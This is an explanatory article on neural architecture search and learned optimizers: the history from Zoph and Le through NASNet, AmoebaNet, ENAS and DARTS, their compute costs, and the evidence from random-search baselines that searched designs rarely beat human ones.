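# Why neural architecture search and learned optimizers have not displaced human-designed architectures

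## The expectation that design would be learned

Automated machine learning (AutoML) covers methods that choose a model's design or training settings by computation instead of by hand. In its best-known branch, neural architecture search (NAS), an algorithm proposes network structures, scores them by performance and keeps the best. Researchers have also developed learned optimizers, which are small neural networks that train other networks. Interest in both grew quickly from 2016, and many of the people involved expected the results to replace human designs in time. That has not happened for the largest models. In late 2026 most of them are still Transformers, an architecture that eight researchers published in 2017, and people also wrote the optimizers and schedules that train them.

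### Architectures, gradients and optimizers

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers are called weights. The architecture, which stays fixed while the weights change, consists of the number of layers, the operation each one performs, and the connections between them. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, estimate that there are about 10^10 candidate architectures for a typical ten-layer network.

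Training sets the weights. It needs a measure of error, the training loss, which for a language model is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The plainest such rule is gradient descent:

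$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $f$ is the loss, $\nabla f$ its gradient, and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

One learning rate for every weight is a crude setting, because gradients in different parts of a network can differ greatly in size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each weight its own step size, worked out from running averages of its past gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, then changed one term and called the result AdamW. It became the standard optimizer for large models, though Muon, another human design, is now taking ground from it. With $g_t$ for the current gradient, and every operation applying to each weight separately, AdamW computes

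$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \left( \frac{\alpha\, \hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1} \right)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $v_t$ a running average of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) set how slowly the two averages forget.
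- $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the same averages with a correction for the first steps, when both are too small because they start from zero.
- $\alpha$ is the base learning rate (0.001 by default), and $\eta_t$ is a multiplier that follows a schedule over the run.
- $\epsilon$ is a tiny number (10^-8) that prevents division by zero.
- $\lambda$ is the weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero that discourages overfitting.

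If a weight's gradient stays much the same from step to step, the ratio $\hat m_t / \sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is close to 1 in size, so the weight moves by about $\alpha$ per step when $\eta_t = 1$, ignoring weight decay. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m_t$ shrinks and the weight hardly moves.

Before AdamW, common software libraries added the decay term to the gradient itself. Adam then divided it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with large gradients decayed less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the term outside the fraction, and in their image-recognition tests the error fell by 15% in relative terms. They found the change by working through the algebra of the existing rule, without any automated search. Later work often uses a slightly different convention, which can confuse readers. Many descriptions, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), multiply $\lambda$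 by the whole learning rate and give 0.1 as a typical value of $\lambda$ for language models. In the original formula, with $\eta_t$ at 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would shrink every weight by a tenth at each step.

Most of these optimizers are now used to train Transformers. A Transformer processes text as a sequence of positions, and its central operation, attention, compares each position with the others and draws information from the relevant ones. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning they had to finish processing each step of a sequence before starting the next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and kept attention. Their model beat the best earlier results on an English-to-German translation benchmark by more than 2 points on the BLEU scale, and took much less time to train. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains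 that a Transformer can process all positions of a training text at once, but that the computation required grows with the square of the text's length because attention compares every pair of positions.

### The crossover argument

The case for expecting computers to take over this design work starts with what happened to features, the properties of an input that a program uses to classify it. Engineers in computer vision spent years writing feature detectors such as SIFT and HOG by hand, and used learning algorithms only to combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too, and did better. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, sees this as the usual pattern in the field, with researchers first programming a whole system, then learning some parts of it, and finally learning all of it. Speech recognition followed a similar path over a longer time. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*,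 recalls a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning systems later relied even less on such knowledge.

Architectures and optimizers are hand-made too. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) opened with the complaint that people still wrote optimization algorithms by hand even though learned features had succeeded. The paper proposed replacing the term $-\alpha_t \nabla f(\theta_t)$ in gradient descent with the output of a small network, $g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$, whose weights $\phi$ come from training. It also argued that a general-purpose rule cannot be best on every problem, so an optimizer that learns the structure of one family of problems should do better on that family. Clune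 made the same complaint about nearly all of the field's tools. His list of parts that an algorithm might discover for itself includes attention, skip connections (links that let a signal bypass a layer), Adam and learning-rate schedules.

The remaining premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper, for which Sutton's essay is the usual reference. He argues that researchers plan as if their computing budget were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem, which helps for a while. But over a slightly longer period the budget grows enormously, and general methods that can use the extra computation do better. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and cites chess and Go as games where search, later combined with learning, outperformed methods built on decades of human insight. Clune applied the same reasoning to the objection that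 architecture search needs too much computation, noting that training deep networks was also computationally demanding in 2010.

These premises lead to the crossover argument. Human designers improve slowly, while automated search improves whenever computation gets cheaper, so the search should eventually overtake them. Clune predicted that searching for architectures would replace designing them by hand "in the years and decades to come", and he expected the same of learning algorithms. He cited evolution, an unintelligent process that produced the human brain, as proof that such a search can succeed, but conceded that it had used unfathomable amounts of computation.

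Clune's forecast was more careful than its summary suggests. He wrote that he was highly uncertain, and that hand-built systems would probably stay ahead in the near to middle term, just as SIFT and HOG had been the better choice before 2012. He gave no date, so the fact that learned systems have not overtaken hand-built ones in seven years does not refute his forecast, though it does count against the more confident versions that circulated at the time.

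The analogy also has weaknesses. Sutton never mentions architecture search or optimizers; other people extended his argument to them. His examples concern knowledge about a particular subject, such as chess positions or vocal tracts, and he recommends building in only general methods that can find such knowledge. A Transformer trained with AdamW is arguably such a method, even though people designed both. In his vision example, the networks that won learned their features within hand-designed architectures. They kept convolution, a human-designed operation that slides one small filter across the whole image.

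The learning signal also differs. A network that learns features receives a gradient for each of its weights from every batch of examples. The search that Le and Zoph described receives one score per candidate, and only after training that candidate. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of each score, but it also leads people to train larger networks, which raises the cost of a full-size trial again. The crossover argument holds only if computing budgets grow faster than the networks being designed, which is a stronger assumption than falling prices. Even Jeff Dean, then head of the research group Google Brain and a leading advocate of architecture search, began a 2018 talk by observing that Moore's law had slowed down (Hart, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*).

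### Google's claims, 2017–2018

Google did the most to publicize the idea. In May 2017, Le and Zoph of Google Brain reported that their system, which they called AutoML, had designed networks on a par with the best human ones on two small benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny labelled photographs) and Penn Treebank (text for testing language models). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented the work at the company's annual developer conference. In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, he hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design networks for their own needs, which he said only a few PhDs could then do. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, Le said of how experts then chose an architecture, "We do it by intuition." The article also reported that the experiments had occupied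 800 graphics processors for several weeks. The Transformer paper, which had several authors from Google Brain, came out the following month.

The claims then extended to larger problems. In *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that earlier results had been confined to small academic datasets. They presented NASNet, a partly searched network that correctly classified 82.7% of the images in the ImageNet validation set. This was 1.2% better than any published result, and it matched the best unpublished one with half the computation. In January 2018, Google's review of its previous year's research (Google, 2018) listed learned optimization algorithms and activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) alongside the searched architectures. The same month, the company turned the idea into a product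 for firms with little expertise. Google's *Cloud AutoML* described the product as based on architecture search and on transfer learning, the reuse of a network already trained on other data. In his talk that spring, Dean stated the ambition most fully, proposing to use data and a great deal of computation instead of a machine-learning expert for each new problem.

By the end of 2018, there was enough evidence for a first comparison of searched networks and human designs, and the results were mixed. Li and Talwalkar (2018) compared the leading networks of each kind in *What is neural architecture search?* On Penn Treebank, the best human design had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 54.4, against 55.7 for the best searched network. On CIFAR-10, a searched network, AmoebaNet-B, had the lowest error, at 2.13% against 2.31% for the human design. It was also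 larger, with 34.9 million weights against 26 million, and full-training searches like the one that produced it took more than 1,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). Li and Talwalkar advised practitioners to spend their resources on tuning existing human designs, though they thought that search could eventually surpass human performance.

### What would count as displacement

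Comparisons like this one leave room for both sides to claim a win, so it helps to fix in advance what "displace" means. A searched or learned design displaces human ones if it passes three tests:

1. It beats the best human design at equal cost.
2. It does so at the largest scale at which people train models.
3. Practitioners adopt it.

A fair comparison between a learned design and a human one uses the same computation to train and run each model, and tunes both with equal care. AmoebaNet-B's lead on CIFAR-10 did not come from such a comparison, because the network was a third larger than the human design it beat. A fair comparison should also count the computation used in the search, although the amount per user is small when thousands of people reuse the design.

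Scale needs its own test because most searches use small models, while the money and interest are in large ones. Adoption is partly a check on the other two tests, since engineers with large bills have every reason to use a method that really saves money. But a method can also go unused because its software is awkward or because engineers stick to what they know. *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML* (Thomas, 2019) offers early evidence on adoption. It reports that Thomas's organisation, fast.ai, had brought state-of-the-art methods to more than 200,000 non-experts, the public Pichai had in mind, without using anything from the AutoML literature. This is the experience of one teaching organisation, and it is evidence only about adoption.

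"Searched" also needs a definition, because people write the search space, the set of designs that a search may consider. Li and Talwalkar observed that people normally build this space around architectures that humans had already found to work. A design counts as searched here if an algorithm chose it from the candidates, regardless of who selected the candidates. The same tests apply to a whole architecture, a single component or an optimizer such as VeLO, the most ambitious learned optimizer. A new human design that replaces an old one, as Muon is replacing AdamW, does not count.

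Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why learned designs have not displaced human ones. The first is that judging a candidate properly requires training it, which takes so much compute that a search can test too few candidates, or only small ones. The second is that advantages measured on small models or short runs shrink or vanish on larger models or longer runs. The third is overfitting to benchmarks, where a search finds designs that suit the dataset and training recipe used to score them but do little for other tasks.

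## The first architecture searches and their cost, 2015–2018

Researchers were using genetic algorithms to propose network structures by the late 1980s, but the field stayed small for almost thirty years. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) trace its growth to the November 2016 paper in which Zoph and Le first described their system.

### The three parts of a search

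*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides every architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a method of evaluation. The strategy picks the next design from the space, usually based on earlier scores. The simplest way to score a design is to train the network and test it on held-out examples.

White and colleagues write the task as two nested problems:

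$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is an architecture from the space $A$, $w$ is its weights, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training examples and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the held-out examples. The problem on the right is an ordinary training run, and the problem on the left compares architectures after each has been trained. A search over 10,000 candidates therefore requires 10,000 training runs unless the program uses a shortcut.

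Strategies for choosing candidate architectures existed before 2016. Elsken and colleagues mention Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. In 2015 it produced the best CIFAR-10 result among networks trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Zoph and Le later used reinforcement learning and far more computation.

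### Zoph and Le's controller

In the system of Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, one neural network, the controller, designs others. The search for an image classifier repeats four steps:

1. The controller, a small recurrent network, outputs a description of a convolutional network one choice at a time. For each layer it picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it. It samples each choice at random from probabilities that depend on the choices before it.
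2. A graphics processor (GPU) trains the described network for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. The program tests the network on 5,000 other images. The reward is the best accuracy over the last five passes, cubed.
4. The program changes the controller's weights so that choices behind high rewards become more probable.

The filter settings alone allow 64 combinations per layer, or about 10^27 designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the connections between layers.

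The fourth step cannot use ordinary gradient descent, because no gradient connects a network's accuracy to the controller's choices. Zoph and Le estimated one with REINFORCE, a standard rule in reinforcement learning. For a batch of $m$ networks, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} (R_k - b)\, \nabla_{\theta} \log p_{\theta}(d_k)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $d_k$ for the description of network $k$, $R_k$ for its reward, and $b$ for a running average of earlier results. The probability $p_{\theta}(d_k)$ that the controller writes this description is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. If a network beats the average, $R_k - b$ is positive, and the update makes every choice in that network more likely, including the bad ones. Only over many networks do the useful choices stand out, which is one reason why the method needs so many training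 runs.

The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Its best design had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le had fixed the positions of its two pooling layers (layers that shrink the image). They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand and tuned the training settings, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best human designs of the time, two versions of DenseNet, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. The more accurate DenseNet was also smaller than the searched network, with 25.6 million weights against 37.4 million. Zoph and Le called the comparison with this version inexact because the DenseNet used a space-saving operation that their network lacked.

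The result on text was clearer. A recurrent cell found by search reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, 3.6 points better than the previous record, but by the end of 2018 a human-designed model held the record again.

The usual figure for the cost, 800 GPUs for 28 days, comes from a footnote in the 2017 paper on NASNet. This equals 22,400 GPU-days, which the footnote misprints as GPU-hours. Elsken and colleagues give three to four weeks, so the total may be somewhat lower.

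A search that used far less computation appeared in the same month, in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016). It ran on 10 GPUs for eight to ten days and trained about 2,700 networks, all plain chains of standard layers. Its best network reached 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.4% for Zoph and Le's, according to a comparison in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017). Real and Moore's team tried to keep human choices out of its own search, which started from single-layer networks with no convolutions, built them up through random mutations, and involved no finishing by hand. The best network it evolved reached 94.6%, while the best human design reached 96.7%. Zoph and Le's higher score therefore came partly from what they had fixed before the search and added after it.

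### NASNet and the repeated cell

CIFAR-10 was too small a dataset to support strong conclusions, but the same procedure required too much compute to run on ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, which large networks process at 299 by 299 pixels or more, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 at 32 by 32. One pass through ImageNet therefore covers about 2,000 times as many pixels.

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues avoided this computation by searching for a part of the network instead of the whole. They had noticed that the best human designs repeat one small pattern of layers many times. Their controller designed two such patterns, called cells. One keeps the image size and the other halves it. Cells do not depend on image size or network depth, so the team could find them on CIFAR-10, stack more copies for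 ImageNet, and train the larger network's weights from scratch.

Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. The operations came from a list of 13 that were common in human-designed networks. People also set the overall layout, the number of copies of the cell, and the number of filters. Even so, White and colleagues count about 10^35 architectures in the search space.

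During the search, Zoph and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks for 20 passes each, then fully trained the best 250 to pick a winner. They report using 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Their appendix gives 450 GPUs, which would explain why *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a later search method, lists 1,800 GPU-days.

On CIFAR-10 the resulting network, NASNet-A, had an average error of 2.40% over five runs, against 2.56% for the best human network. This difference is 16 of the 10,000 test images, and it is smaller than the gap between NASNet-A's average and its best single run (2.19%). ImageNet gave stronger evidence. NASNet-A equalled the 82.7% accuracy of SENet, an unpublished human design, and needed 23.8 billion multiply-add operations per image against SENet's 42.3 billion. Part of its 1.2-point lead over the best published human network may have come from a new training technique,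 ScheduledDropPath, which switches off random paths through the network more and more often as training goes on. A later Google paper put the technique's contribution on ImageNet at 0.3 points.

### AmoebaNet and evolution

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the search needed a trained controller by keeping NASNet's search space and replacing reinforcement learning with evolution. The program keeps a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, and usually makes one random change to the copy, either swapping an operation or rerouting an input. It then trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

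Earlier evolutionary methods usually removed the worst-scoring network from the population, so a network that scored well by luck could stay for the whole search and produce many descendants. If the search instead removes the oldest network, a design survives only if its copies also score well when trained from scratch.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, but evolution got there sooner and found networks that needed less computation. AmoebaNet-A was the best network from the five evolution runs, which together used about 15,750 GPU-days.

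At about NASNet-A's size, AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.3 points above the best human-designed network in the paper's comparison. The comparison left out SENet because its results came from a different version of the dataset. SENet's reported accuracy was 82.7%, only 0.1 points below AmoebaNet-A's. An enlarged AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9%, but it had 469 million weights, while the human-designed networks in the comparison had at most 92 million. It is therefore unclear how much of the record was due to the design and how much to the size.

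AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet. The team had produced it by extending a design found by evolutionary search by hand and tuning it for speed.

| Search | Networks trained | GPU-days | GPU-hours per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 2,700 | 80–100 | under 1 |
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 1,800–2,000 | 2.2–2.4 |
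| AmoebaNet-A (one run) | 20,000 | 3,150 | 3.8 |

The last column is the total divided by the number of networks. It does not adjust for GPU speed, and NASNet's search used faster GPUs than Zoph and Le's. But the number of candidates went up after 2016, so the main reduction in compute clearly came from using less on each one. NASNet's small networks and short runs were a proxy task, a trial that uses less compute and stands in for full-size training.

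### When a search pays for itself

Whether such bills were too high depends on what the search saves later. Suppose that people will train a certain kind of network $n$ times, at a cost of $C$ each time with the existing human design. A search costing $S$ finds a design with a compute multiplier of $g$, meaning that it reaches the same loss with $g$ times less computation. Each later run then costs $C/g$, and the search pays if

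$$S + \frac{nC}{g} < nC, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad S < nC\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

Zoph and Le's search used 22,400 GPU-days. With a multiplier of 1.1, the resulting architecture would save 1/11 of the compute needed for later training, so the search would reduce total compute only if that training would otherwise take more than about 246,000 GPU-days. With a multiplier of 2, the threshold falls to 44,800. A search that uses more compute than all the training it is meant to improve cannot reduce the total with any multiplier.

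A widely reused design can easily pass this test. A thousand teams that each spend 250 GPU-days on training would together save enough compute to offset even the 2016 search. NASNet's search used much less, at 2,000 GPU-days. If NASNet's saving in operations over SENet carried over fully to training time, the multiplier would be about 1.8, and the search would be offset after NASNet had replaced about 4,600 GPU-days of SENet training. This assumption is generous, because operations per image are only a rough guide to training time. Designs also go out of date, and $n$ counts only the runs before a better one arrives; AmoebaNet, for example, followed NASNet by seven months.

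A design that will be used only once justifies much less search. With a multiplier of 1.1, a firm with a single 10 GPU-day job would gain only if the search took less than one GPU-day. A very large training run could justify a search, but only one with tiny trials. At the same multiplier, the search could use at most one eleventh of the final run's computation, and dividing that among 12,800 candidates would leave each with about 1/140,000 of the final run. The search would then depend on differences between very small models holding up at full size.

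The condition leaves out some costs and benefits. Human designers also run experiments, so $S$ should include only the search's cost beyond theirs. If a search succeeds only with probability $p$, the right-hand side must be multiplied by $p$, so a 50% chance of success doubles the threshold. The condition also omits savings from running the finished network and any accuracy gains that training the old design for longer could not achieve.

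### The cost explanation as of 2018

In 2018, cost was a plausible reason for the limited success of architecture search, since few groups could spend thousands of GPU-days on one experiment. Computation on this scale later contributed to a dispute over carbon emissions. Cost also explains why Google's teams searched on small images when they wanted networks for ImageNet. But it does not explain why practitioners would pass over a finished design, which they could use without repeating the search. Google, for example, had released the code for AmoebaNet-A and a trained copy.

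If the compute required was the main obstacle to architecture search, reducing it should have let many more groups run searches, on larger spaces and on the tasks they cared about. The best searched networks would then have clearly outperformed human-designed ones, and practitioners would have adopted them. If the margins stayed small, something else must have been limiting search.

There were already signs that more trials in the same search space would add little. In the AmoebaNet experiments, the accuracy of both evolution and reinforcement learning was levelling off at about the same value by the end of 20,000 trials. Random search came close, with a CIFAR-10 error of about 4% after the models were enlarged, against about 3.5% for the other two, according to Elsken and colleagues. These results suggest that the search space itself limited accuracy. Elsken and colleagues thought search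 was unlikely to greatly outperform human-designed image classifiers, because its spaces were based on those classifiers and could not produce fundamentally different architectures. They also suspected that better training techniques might account for more of the reported gains than better architectures did. It could still be argued that cost was the obstacle, since larger spaces need more computation, and in one small-scale test Real and colleagues found that evolution's advantage was clearest in the largest space they tried.

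Searches were starting to need much less computation by then. According to *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024), researchers identified training every candidate from scratch as the main bottleneck in Zoph and Le's method. Some programs began initializing each new network with the trained weights of an earlier one, and others used weight sharing, in which all candidates draw on the weights of one large network. Both approaches cut the computation required from thousands of GPU-days to a few.

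These searches used less compute because they estimated each candidate network's performance instead of training it fully, but Elsken and colleagues warned that the ranking of candidates can change dramatically when the estimate is too rough. If the searches disappointed, the estimates could be at fault, and compute would still be the obstacle because accurate scores would still require a lot of it. Finding out whether the estimates were at fault requires fully training the chosen networks and comparing them with networks picked at random from the same search space.

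## Cheap search and the random baselines, 2018–2022

The first architecture searches discarded each candidate's trained weights after scoring it. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which kept the weights so that later candidates could reuse them.

### Weight sharing in ENAS

ENAS treats the whole search space as one large network. At each position the network holds every allowed operation, such as a 3×3 filter or a pooling step, and a candidate is a path through some of them. An operation at a given position has one set of weights, which all candidates containing it share. The search alternates between two phases:

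1. The program trains the shared weights for one pass through the training images. For each batch of images, a controller like Zoph and Le's samples a candidate, and the program updates only the weights that this candidate uses.
2. The program freezes the shared weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on one batch of held-out images.

At the end of the search, the program samples several candidate architectures, scores each on a single batch, and trains only the best one from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over 1,000 times less GPU time than earlier methods. The resulting network had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89%, against 2.65% for a small version of NASNet-A.

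Weight sharing assumes that a candidate's accuracy with shared weights indicates how well it would perform if trained separately. This may not hold, because each filter has to work inside many different networks. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) argues that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance.

### Continuous relaxation in DARTS

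Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. Zoph and Le had needed reinforcement learning because a choice between operations has no gradient. DARTS replaces the choice with a mixture, which does have one. Each connection from point $i$ to point $j$ in a cell applies all the candidate operations to its input $x$ and adds up the results:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\, o(x)$$

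Here $O$ is the set of operations, and each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o^{(i,j)}$. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. With eight operations and every $\alpha$ at zero, each operation has a share of 12.5%. If one $\alpha$ rises to 2 and the others stay at zero, that operation's share grows to 51%.

The search then has the two nested levels that every architecture search has, with $\alpha$ describing the architecture and $w$ the weights. An exact solution would require training $w$ to completion after each small change to $\alpha$. DARTS takes one trial step of training instead, and changes $\alpha$ along the gradient

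$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\ \alpha\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the trial step. The program alternates between this update, which uses one half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and an ordinary update of $w$ on the other half. Setting $\xi$ to zero saves computation, but the error of the final network rose from 2.76% to 3.00%.

The search produces a blend of operations, which the program must turn into a definite design, a step called discretization. For each point in an image cell, the program keeps the two incoming connections with the strongest operations and deletes the rest. It then discards the weights, stacks 20 copies of the cell instead of the eight used in the search, and trains the new network from scratch.

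Liu and colleagues ran four searches of one GPU-day each and used another GPU-day to choose among the results. The searches for NASNet and AmoebaNet had used hundreds of times as much computation. The DARTS network had an error of 2.76%, close to the 2.55% of an AmoebaNet of similar size. On ImageNet, under a computation limit meant for phones, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7%, slightly worse than the 26.3% of ShuffleNet, a human design that needed fewer operations.

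### Random search with an equal budget

Both teams had compared their methods with random search, but the comparisons were weak. Pham and colleagues evaluated a single random network. Liu and colleagues took the best of 24 random networks on CIFAR-10 and the best of eight on Penn Treebank. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about the same amount of computation.

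They tested two versions. The first uses early stopping. Every random candidate trains for one pass through the data, the best quarter continue for four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. This let them test over 700 candidates on CIFAR-10 and over 300 on Penn Treebank. The second version trains one set of shared weights on random candidates, uses those weights to score thousands more, and trains the best from scratch.

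| Method | CIFAR-10 error (GPU-days) | Penn Treebank perplexity (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% (10) | 55.9 (2) |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% (9.7) | 55.5 (1.25) |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% (9) | 56.4 (2) |
| Random baseline of Liu and colleagues | 3.29% (4) | 59.4 (2) |

Most of DARTS's apparent advantage over random search came from the weak baseline. However, the results for random search with weight sharing slightly overstate its performance, because Li and Talwalkar tried several settings and reported the best. A repeat with new random seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5 on Penn Treebank instead of 55.5. Six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% test error, so DARTS probably kept a lead of about 0.1 percentage points there.

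Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an easier baseline in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They ran each method ten times with different seeds and compared the networks it chose with ten networks drawn at random, without any selection. On Penn Treebank, the random cells had an average perplexity of 60.1 on held-out text. ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6 and NAO, which uses a learned predictor of accuracy, 62.0. The random cells also varied much less from run to run. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat the random average by about 0.3 and 0.4 points. Yu and colleagues concluded that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling. This overstates their result, because their statistical tests show that the two CIFAR-10 leads were unlikely to be chance, although the leads were small given that the baseline involved no search.

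The broadest comparison came from Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They took eight methods and five image datasets. For each pair, they trained eight searched networks and eight random ones from the method's own search space, with identical training recipes. They then calculated the relative improvement,

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r}$$

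where $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $\text{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 comparisons the improvement was negative, so the search had done worse than no search. Only one method, a DARTS variant called PDARTS, had a positive result on all five datasets. The best single result was a gain of 2.87%, by another variant on CIFAR-100, and the worst was a loss of 3.44%, by ENAS on the same dataset.

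### How reliable the cheap scores were

These results could mean that the search spaces contained nothing much better than average, or that the searches failed to find the better designs. To find out which, Yu and colleagues shrank the spaces until they knew the true performance of every design. For text, this left 32 recurrent cells, and training each one ten times took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then compared the true ranking with the ranking under shared weights using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

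Tau was −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 for the convolutional ones. A tau of 0.195 means that the shared weights ranked a pair of designs correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Yu and colleagues searched the convolutional space without weight sharing, their searches beat random sampling by a significant margin.

That finding partly restores the explanation that search took too much compute, since reliable scores still required training each candidate. But the evidence against weight sharing was mixed, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier Google study found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 when it trained the shared network differently and used only a sample of the candidates.

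*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) exposed a further problem with DARTS by making the search easier, with only a few operations to choose from. In one search space, each connection could be either a 3×3 convolution or a skip connection, the two most common operations in published DARTS cells. DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere, which left cells with hardly any weights to train. In another space, the alternative to the convolution was random noise, and DARTS selected the noise for five of the eight operations in the cell. The networks from that space had a CIFAR-10 error of 6.95%.

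The validation loss kept falling during these searches even when the chosen architectures were getting worse. Zela and colleagues showed this most directly in a space of only 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand. DARTS came close to finding the best one, but after about 40 passes through the data its choice got worse while its validation error stayed low.

They traced the failure to the curvature of the validation loss, meaning how steeply it rises when $\alpha$ moves away from the solution. Discretization moves $\alpha$ in this way by replacing a blend of operations with single ones, which can ruin the network if the curvature is high. Across 24 architectures, the correlation between curvature and final test error was 0.867. Stopping the search when curvature rose quickly reduced the error in the noise space to 4.17% and improved the average result in every space and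 dataset they tested. The failure was therefore largely repairable, but practitioners running DARTS on a new problem in 2018 could not have known that they needed the repair.

### Overfitting to the benchmark

Even accurate training runs depend partly on chance, because the random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs of the same design therefore give slightly different results, so a search that picks the design with the highest score is partly selecting for luck.

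Suppose a search tries 1,000 equally good candidates, each with a true accuracy of 97%, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 97.32%, an apparent gain of 0.32 points. If someone trains the winner again with a new seed, the expected score is 97%. The apparent gain grows with the number of candidates, from about 0.15 points with 10 to 0.25 with 100 and 0.39 with 10,000.

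The assumed noise is realistic. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks from the DARTS space twice each, and accuracy differed between the two runs by 0.13 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the best of ten training runs of one network had an error of 2.62%, and the average was 2.78%. Reporting only the best run would have lowered the reported error by 0.16 points through luck, more than DARTS's lead over random search.

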